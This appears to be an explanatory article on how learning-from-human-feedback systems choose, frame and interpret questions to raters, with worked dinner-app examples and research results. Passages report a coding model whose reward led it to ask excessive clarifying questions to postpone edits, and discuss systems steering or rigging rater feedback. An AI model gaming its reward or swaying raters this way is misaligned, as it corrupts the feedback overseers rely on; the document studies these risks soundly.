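# Safety of query selection in learning from human feedback

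## How a system learns by asking people questions

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which engineers train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, usually because nobody can write the goal as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer could try to compute a score from the robot's sensors, but a simple score often rewards behaviour that leaves the person dissatisfied. Most people can tell a good scrambled egg from a bad one, however, and the method needs little more than that from them. Software shows a person samples of the system's behaviour, records the person's judgements and fits a scoring rule to them.

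A *query* is anything that a system or its operators put to a person for a judgement that the system then learns from, such as two outputs to compare, one output to rate, or a question in words. The *rater* is the person who responds, who may be a paid annotator, an ordinary user or a supervisor. The *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour by how much people want it. Nobody has written this rule down, so engineers train a neural network, the *reward model*, to estimate it. The *policy* is the part of the system that chooses actions or writes text. When the policy learns by trial and error to earn higher scores from the reward model, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called it the central method for tuning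 the leading language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Query selection is the choice of what to show the rater. It matters for safety because the answers are the system's main evidence about the goal, and poorly chosen questions can leave it with a wrong estimate of that goal. A separate concern arises when the system helps choose the questions and scores better after some answers than others, because it could then favor questions likely to get the answers that raise its score.

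### One turn of the loop

An app that plans a household's dinners might start with only a rough estimate of the cook's tastes. It picks a query, such as lentil curry or roast chicken, and the cook chooses the curry. The app raises its estimate for curry relative to chicken, and probably for other spiced or meatless dishes too, because its reward model scores dishes by their features. It then changes next week's plan to match. Its estimate still has gaps, so it picks another pair of dishes and repeats the process.

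Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind built this cycle out of three processes that run at the same time. In the first, the policy plays an Atari game or moves a simulated robot, and adjusts itself to get more reward from the current reward model. In the second, the software cuts pairs of one- to two-second clips from that behaviour and sends them to a person. The person marks one clip as better, marks the two as equal, or says they can't be compared, in which case the software drops the pair. The third process keeps refitting the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

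The method needed little human time. Contractors spent three to five seconds on an average query, and with 700 comparisons the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which has access to the true score, on a set of simulated robotics tasks. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 queries in under an hour, though the researchers answered those queries themselves. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model scored the rest. Each answer, and each decision about what to ask, therefore affects a great deal of behaviour that no person saw.

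### Kinds of query

Comparison is the most common form of query. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with language models built by the AI company Anthropic and choose between two candidate replies at every turn. Some had instructions to pick the more helpful reply, while others, whose job was to provoke bad behaviour, had instructions to pick the more harmful one. A choice therefore meant opposite things in the two halves of the data. A query can also offer more than two options. The raters in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) picked the best of four texts, which spreads the effort of reading the prompt over more candidates.

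A rating scores a single output on a scale, and a thumbs up or down is a rating with two values. Ratings are convenient to collect because each concerns only one output, but the rater has nothing to compare that output with, and people's standards drift. Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for raters to give consistent comparisons between outputs than consistent scores. In their tests with a simulated rater, comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, but neither form was consistently better on Atari games. Arbital's essay *Efficient feedback* adds that comparisons also suit a system that is improving. Trainers want the standard to rise with the system, and a comparison still means the same thing for better outputs, whereas somebody has to keep readjusting a scale.

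A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and it does not reveal why the rater made it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which reward models trained on such limited information credited the wrong features of the behaviour. Answers given in words can carry far more. If a dinner app asks "Is there anything you can't eat?", the reply could rule out a hundred dishes at once. The system then has the difficult task of turning a sentence into a change in its scores.

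A system can query people without asking an explicit question. For example, the makers of a product can treat what users do next as the answer, such as whether they keep a suggested edit or come back with a complaint.

### Who chooses the query

Often nobody chooses the queries with learning in mind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. The prompts came mostly from customers who typed them into a test page, with a limit of 200 per user, and partly from hired labelers. The models wrote the candidate replies, and a team of 40 contractors judged them. The queries therefore depended on what customers happened to want and what the models happened to produce.

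A program that picks its own queries may draw pairs at random or follow a *selection rule*, a procedure for finding the queries it is most likely to learn from. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once, generated about ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this did worse than random choice.

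The policy can also ask the questions itself. Cursor, a code editor company, trains its coding model Composer on real users' reactions, and *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an unintended result. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it was not penalized for code it did not write. Training therefore made it more likely to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too often. The company says the rate of edits would have dropped steeply if its monitoring had not caught the trend. It then changed the reward. This is Cursor's own account, and it does not describe the questions swaying users. The questions benefited Composer under this reward because they postponed risky edits, whatever the user replied.

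### From an answer to an estimate

To learn from an answer, a system needs some assumption about how answers arise. Casper and colleagues write the general form as y = f(H, x, ε), where the answer y depends on the person H, the example x and some random noise ε. A *response model* fills in the function f. For comparisons nearly everyone uses the same one, which goes back to work on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

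P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options, and β, the rationality constant, sets how reliably the rater picks the better one. Suppose curry is worth 2 to the cook, chicken is worth 1, and β is 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the cook will choose curry about 73 times in 100 and chicken the rest, even though the cook's tastes stay the same. At β = 0, both options are equally likely to be chosen, whatever their rewards. At β = 5, the cook picks curry more than 99 times in 100, and as β grows without limit, the rater approaches perfect consistency.

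The app learns by using the formula in reverse, inferring preferences from choices. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to curry being better by 1 and chicken being better by 1. With β = 1, one tap on curry raises the probability that curry is better from 0.5 to 0.73, and three taps in a row raise it to about 0.95. With β = 5, one tap would raise it above 0.99. The value of β therefore determines how much weight each answer gets, and an app that sets it too high becomes confident too early. Large systems seldom track explicit probabilities like these. Instead, they use the same formula to adjust the reward model's parameters until its predicted choices fit the choices people made.

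Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Comparisons alone also cannot separate β from the scale of the rewards, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every prediction unchanged. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the learned rewards to a fixed average and spread. They compared the formula to the Elo system in chess, in which the gap between two players' points predicts how often the stronger one wins.

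Some inconsistency in a rater's answers is useful. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rater who errs more often on close calls reveals how far apart the options are, while one who never errs reveals only their order. But this benefit depends on errors that follow the formula, and people also make mistakes on easy choices. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is random. That assumption lowers the cook's 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps the probability of any answer at 0.95, even when one option is much better.

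Real raters depart from the formula in other ways, and it is hard to measure how far because nobody can look up a person's true reward function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, avoids this problem by using simulated raters whose rewards are known. One follows the formula with β = 1. Another picks the wrong option a tenth of the time, and another gives more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. These are useful stress tests, though the researchers acknowledge that no single one of them may match a real person. The formula also has no term for the wording of the query or the order of the options, so changing either leaves its prediction the same.

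### Training in stages and learning while acting

The loop can run once or many times. In staged training, engineers collect the answers, fit the reward model, freeze it, and only then optimise the policy against it. InstructGPT's training came close to this. Ouyang and colleagues note that the steps can repeat, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. In online learning, engineers keep collecting new answers while the policy changes.

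Collecting queries online, as the policy trains, has practical advantages. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their queries at the start, using a simulated rater, the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless identical rallies. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of the method, traces the problem to the training data. The reward model is trained on outputs from the initial policy, most of them mediocre, so its estimates become unreliable as the policy starts to produce higher-scoring outputs.

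Many developers settle somewhere between the two. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week and sent the new models back to the crowdworkers, who preferred the resulting assistant to one trained on a fixed set of answers. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), for Llama 2 Meta began with 1.5 million existing comparisons and kept using them as new ones came in. Cursor can ship a new version of Composer every five hours. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), new judgements arrive every few hundred training steps. Another model, called the "expert", supplies them, which removes the human bottleneck but means that people no longer provide the feedback.

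The choice between staged and online training also affects the system's incentive to *steer* answers, meaning to influence them to serve its objective rather than accuracy. Under strict staging, people give all their answers before optimisation begins, so the policy cannot alter them. It may still exploit mistakes that the raters made or the reward model learned, which is a serious but separate problem. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that when a system learns its reward function while maximising it, the person's feedback becomes something the system can optimise. They call such a learning process *riggable* if the system's actions can shift its expected outcome. Their argument is mathematical, with small toy experiments, and does not show how often deployed systems steer feedback.

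A system has an incentive to influence people's feedback when its objective extends past the moment of answering, either because it counts rewards it will collect under the updated estimate or because, as with Composer, the user's reaction is itself part of the reward. Frequent updates alone do not create this incentive. In a weekly scheme, the reward model stays fixed during each round of optimisation, so the policy gains no reward in that round by changing what raters will say in the next.

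### Where the dinner app can go wrong

A system that learns by asking questions can go wrong in choosing a query, framing it, or interpreting the answer. A meal-planning app might compare curries with roasts for months and never ask whether anyone in the house has a nut allergy. Framing covers a query's wording, order, answer options and accompanying material. The app might sway the cook by showing the curry at the top with a glossy photograph and the chicken below it as a line of text. It might also misread the answer, for example by recording a preference for lentils when the cook chose the lentil curry only because the chicken was still frozen.

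All of this can happen to an app that gains nothing from any particular answer. Now suppose that its makers score it by the share of planned dinners that the household actually cooks, and that curry nearly always gets cooked because it is quick. The app then scores better if it asks on a busy evening, when the cook is most likely to say "curry", so it has an incentive to wait for one. Whether training has taught it to do so is a separate question, which we can check by looking at when it asks.

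## How the system chooses which question to ask

A dinner app with 100 recipes could ask its cook to compare 4,950 different pairs of dishes, but the cook might answer only one question a day. The selection rule determines which pairs the app asks about. Under most rules, the software gathers a pool of candidate queries, scores each by how useful its answer is likely to be, and asks the one with the highest score. Planning the best whole sequence of questions is NP-hard, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) note in *Asking Easy Questions*, which means that no known method does it quickly for large problems. Most rules are therefore greedy, meaning they pick the best next question without considering later ones.

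### Four ways to score a query

The simplest score measures disagreement within an ensemble, a set of reward models each trained on a different random sample of the answers so far. The models tend to make the same prediction where those answers settle a question, and their predictions differ more elsewhere. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the score as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models predicting that the rater will prefer A to B. The score reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the models split evenly and falls to zero when they all agree. Christiano and colleagues used three models by default, so under this formula every candidate would score either 0 for a unanimous vote or about 0.22 for a two-to-one split.

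Volume removal, a popular method in robotics, treats the possible reward functions as a space in which each point is one hypothesis about what the rater wants. An answer makes some hypotheses less likely, and the rule looks for the question whose answer should remove the most probability from the space:

score(Q) = 1 − Σ P(q)²

P(q) is the probability of answer q, averaged over all the hypotheses, and the sum runs over the possible answers. With two options, the score has a maximum of 0.5, which it reaches whenever the system assigns both answers equal probability.

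Information gain is the expected fall in the system's uncertainty from hearing the answer, in bits. It relies on entropy, written H, which is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin, about 0.47 bits for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and 0 for a certain outcome:

score(Q) = H(answer) − average over hypotheses of H(answer, given the hypothesis)

H(answer) measures how hard the answer is for the system to predict. The average that the formula subtracts measures how unpredictable the answer would still be if the system knew what the rater wanted, which is how unsure the rater is. A query scores well when the system cannot predict the answer but the rater can answer confidently.

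Disagreement, volume removal and information gain all measure learning for its own sake. Expected value of information measures how much better the system's next decision is likely to be if it asks first:

score(Q) = Σ P(q) · max E[r(a) | q] − max E[r(a)]

E[r(a)] is the expected reward of an action a under the system's current beliefs, and each maximum is taken over the actions available to the system. The system works out which action it would take after each possible answer, averages the expected rewards of those actions, and subtracts the reward it would expect if it acted without asking. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) built a robot controller on this idea in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*. Their printed formula takes the maximum inside the average over hypotheses, which would always make the terms cancel to zero, so the version above follows their written description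 instead.

### One example under each rule

Suppose the app has two hypotheses about the cook, that she loves hot food or that she dislikes it, and gives each a probability of 0.5. Query 1 asks whether she would like tomorrow's curry hotter. A cook who loves hot food says yes with probability 0.9, and one who dislikes it with probability 0.1. Query 2 shows her the same curry twice and asks which she prefers, so she picks the first copy with probability 0.5 under either hypothesis.

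For both queries, the app assigns probability 0.5 to each answer. Volume removal therefore gives both its maximum score, 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, although the answer to query 2 can't give the app any information. Information gain gives query 1 a score of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. It gives query 2 a score of 1 − 1 = 0, because the cook is equally likely to choose either of the identical curries under both hypotheses.

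The app calculates the value of information relative to a decision, such as whether to plan a hot curry or a roast. Suppose the curry is worth 10 points to a cook who loves hot food and 2 to one who doesn't, and the roast is worth 6 to either. Without asking, the app expects 6 points from each dish. If the cook answers yes to query 1, the curry is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points, so the app plans the curry. If the cook answers no, it plans the roast for 6 points. The two answers are equally likely, so the app expects an average of 7.6 points if it asks. Query 1 is therefore worth 1.6 points, while query 2 is worth nothing.

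Information gain and the value of information can rank questions differently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone in the house has a nut allergy, and the cook would certainly report it if asked. The question carries only 0.08 bits because the answer is almost surely no, so information gain ranks it far below the question about the curry. But suppose the app is choosing between the roast and a peanut satay, which is worth 9 points to a household without the allergy and −200 to one with it. Without asking, the app would plan the satay, with an expected value of 6.91 points. If it asked first, the expected value would be 8.97, so the allergy question is worth about 2.1 points, more than the question about the curry. Information gain does not measure how harmful a mistake would be, so an app that relies on it alone could spend months comparing curries without asking about nuts.

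The value of information can also miss questions that will matter later. Myers and colleagues calculate it only for the action the system is about to take, and they assume the system will ask nothing more before the task ends. An app with no nut dish in this week's plan would give the allergy question no value until a satay came up.

### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues proved that the flaw in the example occurs in every task, because a query made of identical options always gets the highest score that volume removal can give. They explained that the rule had still worked well in practice because the top-scoring query is hard to find, and the search software usually stops at another high-scoring query, which may be more informative.

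Near-copies cause more trouble than exact copies, because a search is more likely to find them. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for plates. It starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. If it picks the question that would remove the most hypotheses, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect rater's answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but a real person can't tell the two speeds apart. Information gain scores this question low because the response model predicts nearly a coin toss under almost every hypothesis. Disagreement measured by counting votes ignores how weak each preference is. If half the ensemble slightly favours 4.9 and half slightly favours 5.1, the query gets the maximum score of 0.25.

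Simulations compared the two rules on four tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, with 100 simulated raters. The system learned the raters' reward functions faster on all four tasks with information gain, which picks easier questions. Letting raters answer "about equal" improved volume removal, because it no longer ranked questions with identical options highest, but learning was still slower than with information gain. Raters also gave fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially to early questions, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

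They then tested the two rules, information gain and volume removal, on 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule and in random order, and rated how easy it was to choose an answer. People found the information-gain questions easier in every setting. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study did not test random questions on people, so these results only compare information gain with volume removal. Participants had also ranked the relevant features of the task beforehand to keep their answers consistent, which paid annotators and ordinary users seldom do. Information gain avoids hard questions only where the response model identifies them as hard.

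When a system asks one question at a time, the rater has to wait after every answer while the software updates its estimates and searches for the next question. Systems therefore often pick a batch of queries at once. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) explain in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that picking the highest-scoring queries produces near-duplicates, because similar queries score highly for the same reason. They instead choose sets of queries that are both informative and different from one another.

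### Deciding when to ask and when to stop

Every question takes the rater's time, so a selection rule also needs a way to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain of each query, and the robot stops asking when even the best remaining query has a negative total. They proved that stopping at that point is optimal, because information has diminishing returns and no later question can be expected to gain more than the best one available now. The cost can depend on the question, and one version assigns a higher cost to comparisons in which many features change at once.

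A robot can use the same kind of calculation to choose which sort of evidence to collect. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) proved that a robot in their setting learns most by collecting demonstrations before asking people for comparisons. Demonstrations give it a rough idea of what the person wants, and comparisons then refine that idea.

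In the method of Myers and colleagues, the robot calculates the value of information for possible queries at each step of its task, and it asks the best one only if that value exceeds a threshold. In one of their driving examples, the car is stuck behind a slower vehicle and has no lane to its left. A cautious user would probably want it to slow down and an impatient one would want it to overtake on the right, so the car asks which to do.

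They tested this with 22 people, who answered a simulated car's questions as it drove, against one baseline that asked at random moments and another that asked whenever the car's estimate of its best action was uncertain enough. With the value-of-information rule, the car asked about 8 questions on average, and its speed ended up about 8% away from what the user wanted. With the uncertainty baseline, it asked about 10 questions and was 15% off. On average, more than eight of the uncertainty baseline's questions were the same as the one at the step before, while the value-of-information rule never repeated a question this way. A rule based only on uncertainty may keep asking because uncertainty can stay high after an unhelpful answer. People rated the value-of-information rule's questions as better timed than those from either baseline. It also scored higher than the uncertainty baseline on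 their other ratings, such as how well the car drove, but those differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

A language model that asks users clarifying questions also has to choose between asking and acting, but it usually has no explicit formula or threshold for doing so. Instead, the rewards in its training shape how often it asks. Training pushed Composer, Cursor's coding model, towards asking too often because its reward did not penalize questions.

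Raters can bias a model against asking clarifying questions. A question helps only after the user has responded, so a rater who judges one reply at a time may prefer a finished answer even if it rests on a guess. One correction is to score the whole exchange, including the answer the model gives after the user's reply, and to deduct something for each question. The model then benefits from asking only when the reply is likely to improve its final answer by more than the deduction, which is a form of the value-of-information rule. Engineers cannot read the model's threshold for asking directly, so they have to check its behaviour, for example by comparing how often it asks when a request is ambiguous and when it is clear.

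### What selection gains over random choice

Choosing queries at random takes almost no computation, so a selection rule has to beat it by enough to justify the extra computation. Early evidence was mixed. Christiano and colleagues found that their disagreement rule did worse than random choice on some tasks. They called the rule a crude approximation and wrote that queries would ideally depend on the expected value of information. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that choosing queries by disagreement helped on some simulated robot-arm tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others.

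*LEMUR* (2026) describes a more recent test in simulated control. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as it needed and kept the pairs with the most uncertain predictions. This improved performance modestly, but random sampling achieved most of that performance without uncertainty estimates. The amount of behaviour that each query covered mattered much more than which clips it contained. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that the reward model learned more per query from longer clips.

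Research on language models often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The language model's own probabilities imply a reward for each reply. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) first picked the prompts on which the model's replies were most uncertain, and then the pairs of replies with the largest gap in implied reward. A disagreement rule, by contrast, tends to pick close calls. They wanted to catch rankings that were confidently wrong, because correcting those changes the model most. On models of about a billion parameters, the method raised the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the trained model's output, by 1 to 6% on average. They used GPT-4 as the judge because it gave the same answer twice on more than 90% of 50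 test pairs, against about 60% for GPT-3.5.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, collecting comparisons during training, and found no consistent advantage over random pairs. On one 1.7-billion-parameter model, there was no reliable difference when a strong reward model was the judge, and selection did worse than random choice when GPT-5-mini was the judge. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a pretrained model's own replies are already varied and relevant, so almost any pair of them is useful.

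Selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes collapsed when trained to be less harmful. Its average score on general ability tests fell by about 10 points with random pairs, with wide variation between runs, but hardly changed with selected pairs. The benefit was smaller on the other models. Oh and colleagues tried only one selection rule, and they leave open whether the result holds for models of 70 billion parameters or more.

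Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared many more rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. For each prompt, they generated replies with 30 open models, let each rule choose two, and had a language model judge which was better. They then used each resulting dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model.

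| How the rule chooses the pair | Average gain of the language model on four benchmarks | Gain of the reward model on its benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Likely best replies (Double Thompson Sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best replies (MaxMinLCB) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | 0.127 | 0.312 |
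| Large predicted gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same small and large model (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The researchers treat differences below 0.008 on the language-model benchmarks and below 0.02 on the reward-model benchmark as noise. By that standard, the uncertainty rule was worse than random choice for training the language model and no better for training the reward model. The rules that look for the best replies also did worse than random, because they often paired two strong replies, and the judge's choice between them gave little information. The rules that look for large gaps did much better. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their comparisons outperformed one trained on 60,000 random ones.

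Muldrew's rule also favours large gaps, but it brought no improvement in the tests by Oh and colleagues. Much of the difference from the *ActiveUltraFeedback* results probably comes from the candidate replies. Oh and colleagues drew both replies in a pair from the model in training, so even the largest gap may have been small. *ActiveUltraFeedback* drew replies from models ranging from very weak to strong, so its pool contained large gaps for a selection rule to find. It also estimated quality with a trained ensemble, whereas Oh and colleagues relied on the reward implied by the model itself. *ActiveDPO* (2025) also argues against favouring large gaps, because as the reward estimate improves, the model already ranks more of the pairs with the largest predicted gaps correctly and learns nothing new from them.

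*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports more favourable results, with consistent improvements over existing methods in the accuracy of reward models and in how well those models pick the best of several replies. Selection appears to help most when few answers can be collected and most candidate questions are uninformative, as when a robot learns a handful of weights from 15 questions. The three studies led by Muldrew, Oh and Melikidze all used labels from language models. Human raters tire and guess, so easy questions might be more useful with people than these experiments suggest, but none of the three studies tested that.

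### What selection can get wrong without any incentive

A selection rule can damage what a system learns even when the system gains nothing from any particular answer, partly because the rule often favours the queries that people answer worst. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if two dishes differ by 3 points and β is 1, the cook picks the better one about 95 times in 100, and a single answer makes the app 95% sure which is better. If they differ by 0.1, she picks the better one about 52 times in 100, and the app needs roughly 600 answers to be equally sure. A rule that seeks out close calls without allowing for noise could use up all the cook's patience on a choice that hardly affects her dinner.

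Unfamiliar queries have the same problem. An ensemble of reward models disagrees most about outputs unlike its training data, and these may be unfamiliar to the rater too. *ActiveDPO* adds that on very noisy data, different selection methods should perform about equally well, so the extra computation helps little. If the response model also assumes that people answer more reliably than they do, the system will be overconfident in the errors it learns from these queries.

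Selection also makes the sample unrepresentative. Suppose the developers of the dinner app use the answers they have already collected to measure how often its reward model predicts the cook's choices. If the app asked only about pairs on which its models disagreed, the reward model might be right on 60% of those pairs but 90% of ordinary ones. Statisticians can correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case that were less likely to be included, but only if every case had some chance of being included. A rule that always picks the highest-scoring pairs gives most pairs no chance, so the developers would need a separate set of randomly chosen queries to measure the reward model fairly.

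DeltaQwen always paired one reply from a small Qwen model with one from a large one. The language model trained on these pairs did best on average, but the reward model gained only 0.100, against 0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. A developer who looked only at the language model's scores would have missed the problem, which could matter later if the same reward model were used to judge other systems' outputs. *ActiveDPO* reports a related result, in which a dataset that worked best for one model gave the worst win rate for another. The two models had started with different training data and needed different comparisons.

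The most serious problem arises when the reward model is confident and wrong. Information gain, value of information and disagreement all depend on the system's uncertainty. If the app considers only hypotheses in which the household can eat nuts, the allergy question scores zero on all three measures and the app never asks it. An ensemble offers limited protection because its members learn from the same answers. If none of those answers involved nuts, the models may well all make the same mistake. Further queries then go to topics on which the models still differ, and the error goes uncorrected.

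Choosing pairs with large predicted gaps can uncover some of these errors, since a confident mistake shows up as a large gap in the wrong direction, but only if the software generates such a pair as a candidate. Choosing some queries at random is another safeguard, but it works slowly for rare problems. If one pair in 200 would reveal the allergy and the app picks a tenth of its queries at random, the random queries will reveal it about once in every 2,000 questions, which is more than five years at one question a day. Rules that choose queries by their worst possible outcome instead address the harm that acting on the answers might do, and they too can consider only outcomes that the system represents.

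## How the wording and layout of a question change the answer

After a selection rule picks a subject, the system or its designers still have to word the question and lay out the possible answers. The dinner app could ask the cook "Do you want tomorrow's curry hotter?" or "Do you want it milder?", and it could give her two buttons or three. These choices change people's answers, but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for them. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey example in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

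Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) explain why wording and layout change answers in *Position*, which argues that AI developers should borrow methods from survey research. People answer a question in four steps. They work out what it means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgement, and fit that judgement to the answers on offer. The framing can interfere with any of these steps. People may also take shortcuts, such as settling for the first acceptable option, agreeing with whatever the question proposes, or avoiding answers that trigger follow-up questions. Opinion questions are the most affected, because people often form an opinion only when asked.

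Most of the experiments below used paid raters who labelled short texts. Comparing two long replies is a different task, so these effects may be larger or smaller in RLHF.

### One task in five layouts

Framing effects change the recorded answers, and some also change the model trained on those answers. To measure both, researchers have to collect labels for the same items under several framings and train a model on each set of labels. Kern and colleagues did this with 917 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The raters judged whether tweets contained hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. The researchers presented the same 3,000 tweets in five layouts, with three raters per tweet in each layout, and assigned raters to layouts at random.

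In the first layout, raters used a single screen to tick every label that applied. Two others showed each tweet on two consecutive screens, with one question on each, and differed in which question came first. In the remaining two, raters answered one question for their whole batch of up to 50 tweets, then went through the batch again with the other question.

The researchers then trained BERT, a language model often used for text classification, on each set of labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it. The test labels came from all five layouts.

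| Layout | Share labelled offensive | Share labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| Two passes, hate speech first | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
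| Two passes, offensive first | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

Raters applied both labels least often on the single screen, where they could tick one box and move on. For offensive language, the layout also affected the models trained on the labels. The model trained on single-screen labels scored 2 to 3 points lower than the others, and it did worst even on test labels from its own layout. Its predictions also agreed less with those of the other models. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.68 to 0.75 between this model and each of the others, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 among the others.

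For hate speech, the layout changed the labels by up to 7 points but had no consistent effect on accuracy. The majority labels from different layouts agreed only moderately (alpha of 0.48 to 0.60), but the models' predictions agreed more closely (0.75 to 0.84), probably because training averaged out much of the disagreement.

The remedy from survey research is to ask one question at a time. Doing so with the hate speech question first raised accuracy by 2 points for offensive language and 1.4 for hate speech, but required up to twice as many screens. By ROC-AUC, however, the single-screen model was marginally the best for hate speech. Both scores measure how well a model predicts people's answers, and there is no independent standard for which answers are right. If all five layouts are equally valid, the form's designer partly decides what the model will count as offensive.

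### The order of items and the position of options

Question order can matter more than it did in that experiment. *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which 1,007 people labelled 20 tweets. According to Kern and colleagues, raters marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. The equivalent gap in the later two-screen layouts was 1.4 points. For offensive language, the share in the earlier experiment was slightly lower when the question came first (33.8%) than when it came second (35.4%).

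The order of the items also has an effect. In a 2024 experiment by Jacob Beck and co-workers, raters became less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through them. They may have been tired, bored or comparing each tweet with worse ones they had just seen, and the experiment could not separate these explanations. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an example of such comparison. After scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, one rater reported giving the next texts lower subjectivity scores than they might otherwise have received. The researchers did not test this impression.

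Survey designers deal with order effects by showing items in a different random order to each person. Order still affects each rater, but it no longer pushes them all the same way, so a shared bias becomes disagreement between raters, which averages out as answers accumulate. The Estonian project used random orders, and its researchers suspect this explains some of the differences between their raters' scores. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people disagree about offensive language, lists item order among the influences it does not account for.

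Eckman and colleagues call random order incompatible with selection rules that try to choose the most informative next question. In 2024 they knew of no research that had considered both the model's need for informative items and the effect of item order on raters. A rule that looks for borderline hate speech might show someone ten vicious posts in a row, each making the next seem milder. Choosing queries in batches could help, because the items within each batch can be shuffled, although the rule still decides which items a rater sees in the same session.

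The position of two options on the screen could bias a comparison in the same way. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human raters showed little position bias overall, choosing the second of two randomly ordered replies almost exactly half the time. Three language models acting as judges all favoured the second reply, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. Position therefore matters more in experiments that use language models as judges, such as those by Muldrew, Oh and Melikidze.

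Random placement does not fully correct this bias. *OSCAR* (2026) derives what happens when each option appears first half the time:

average P(A preferred to B) = ½ [σ(βx + b) + σ(βx − b)]

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), x is the difference in reward, β is the rationality constant from the Bradley–Terry formula, and b is the strength of the bias toward the first option. Suppose curry is worth 1 point more than chicken, and β and b are both 1. The cook chooses curry 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, for an average of 69%. Without position bias, she would choose it 73% of the time. An app that ignores position still learns that she prefers curry, but it estimates β as 0.80 instead of 1.

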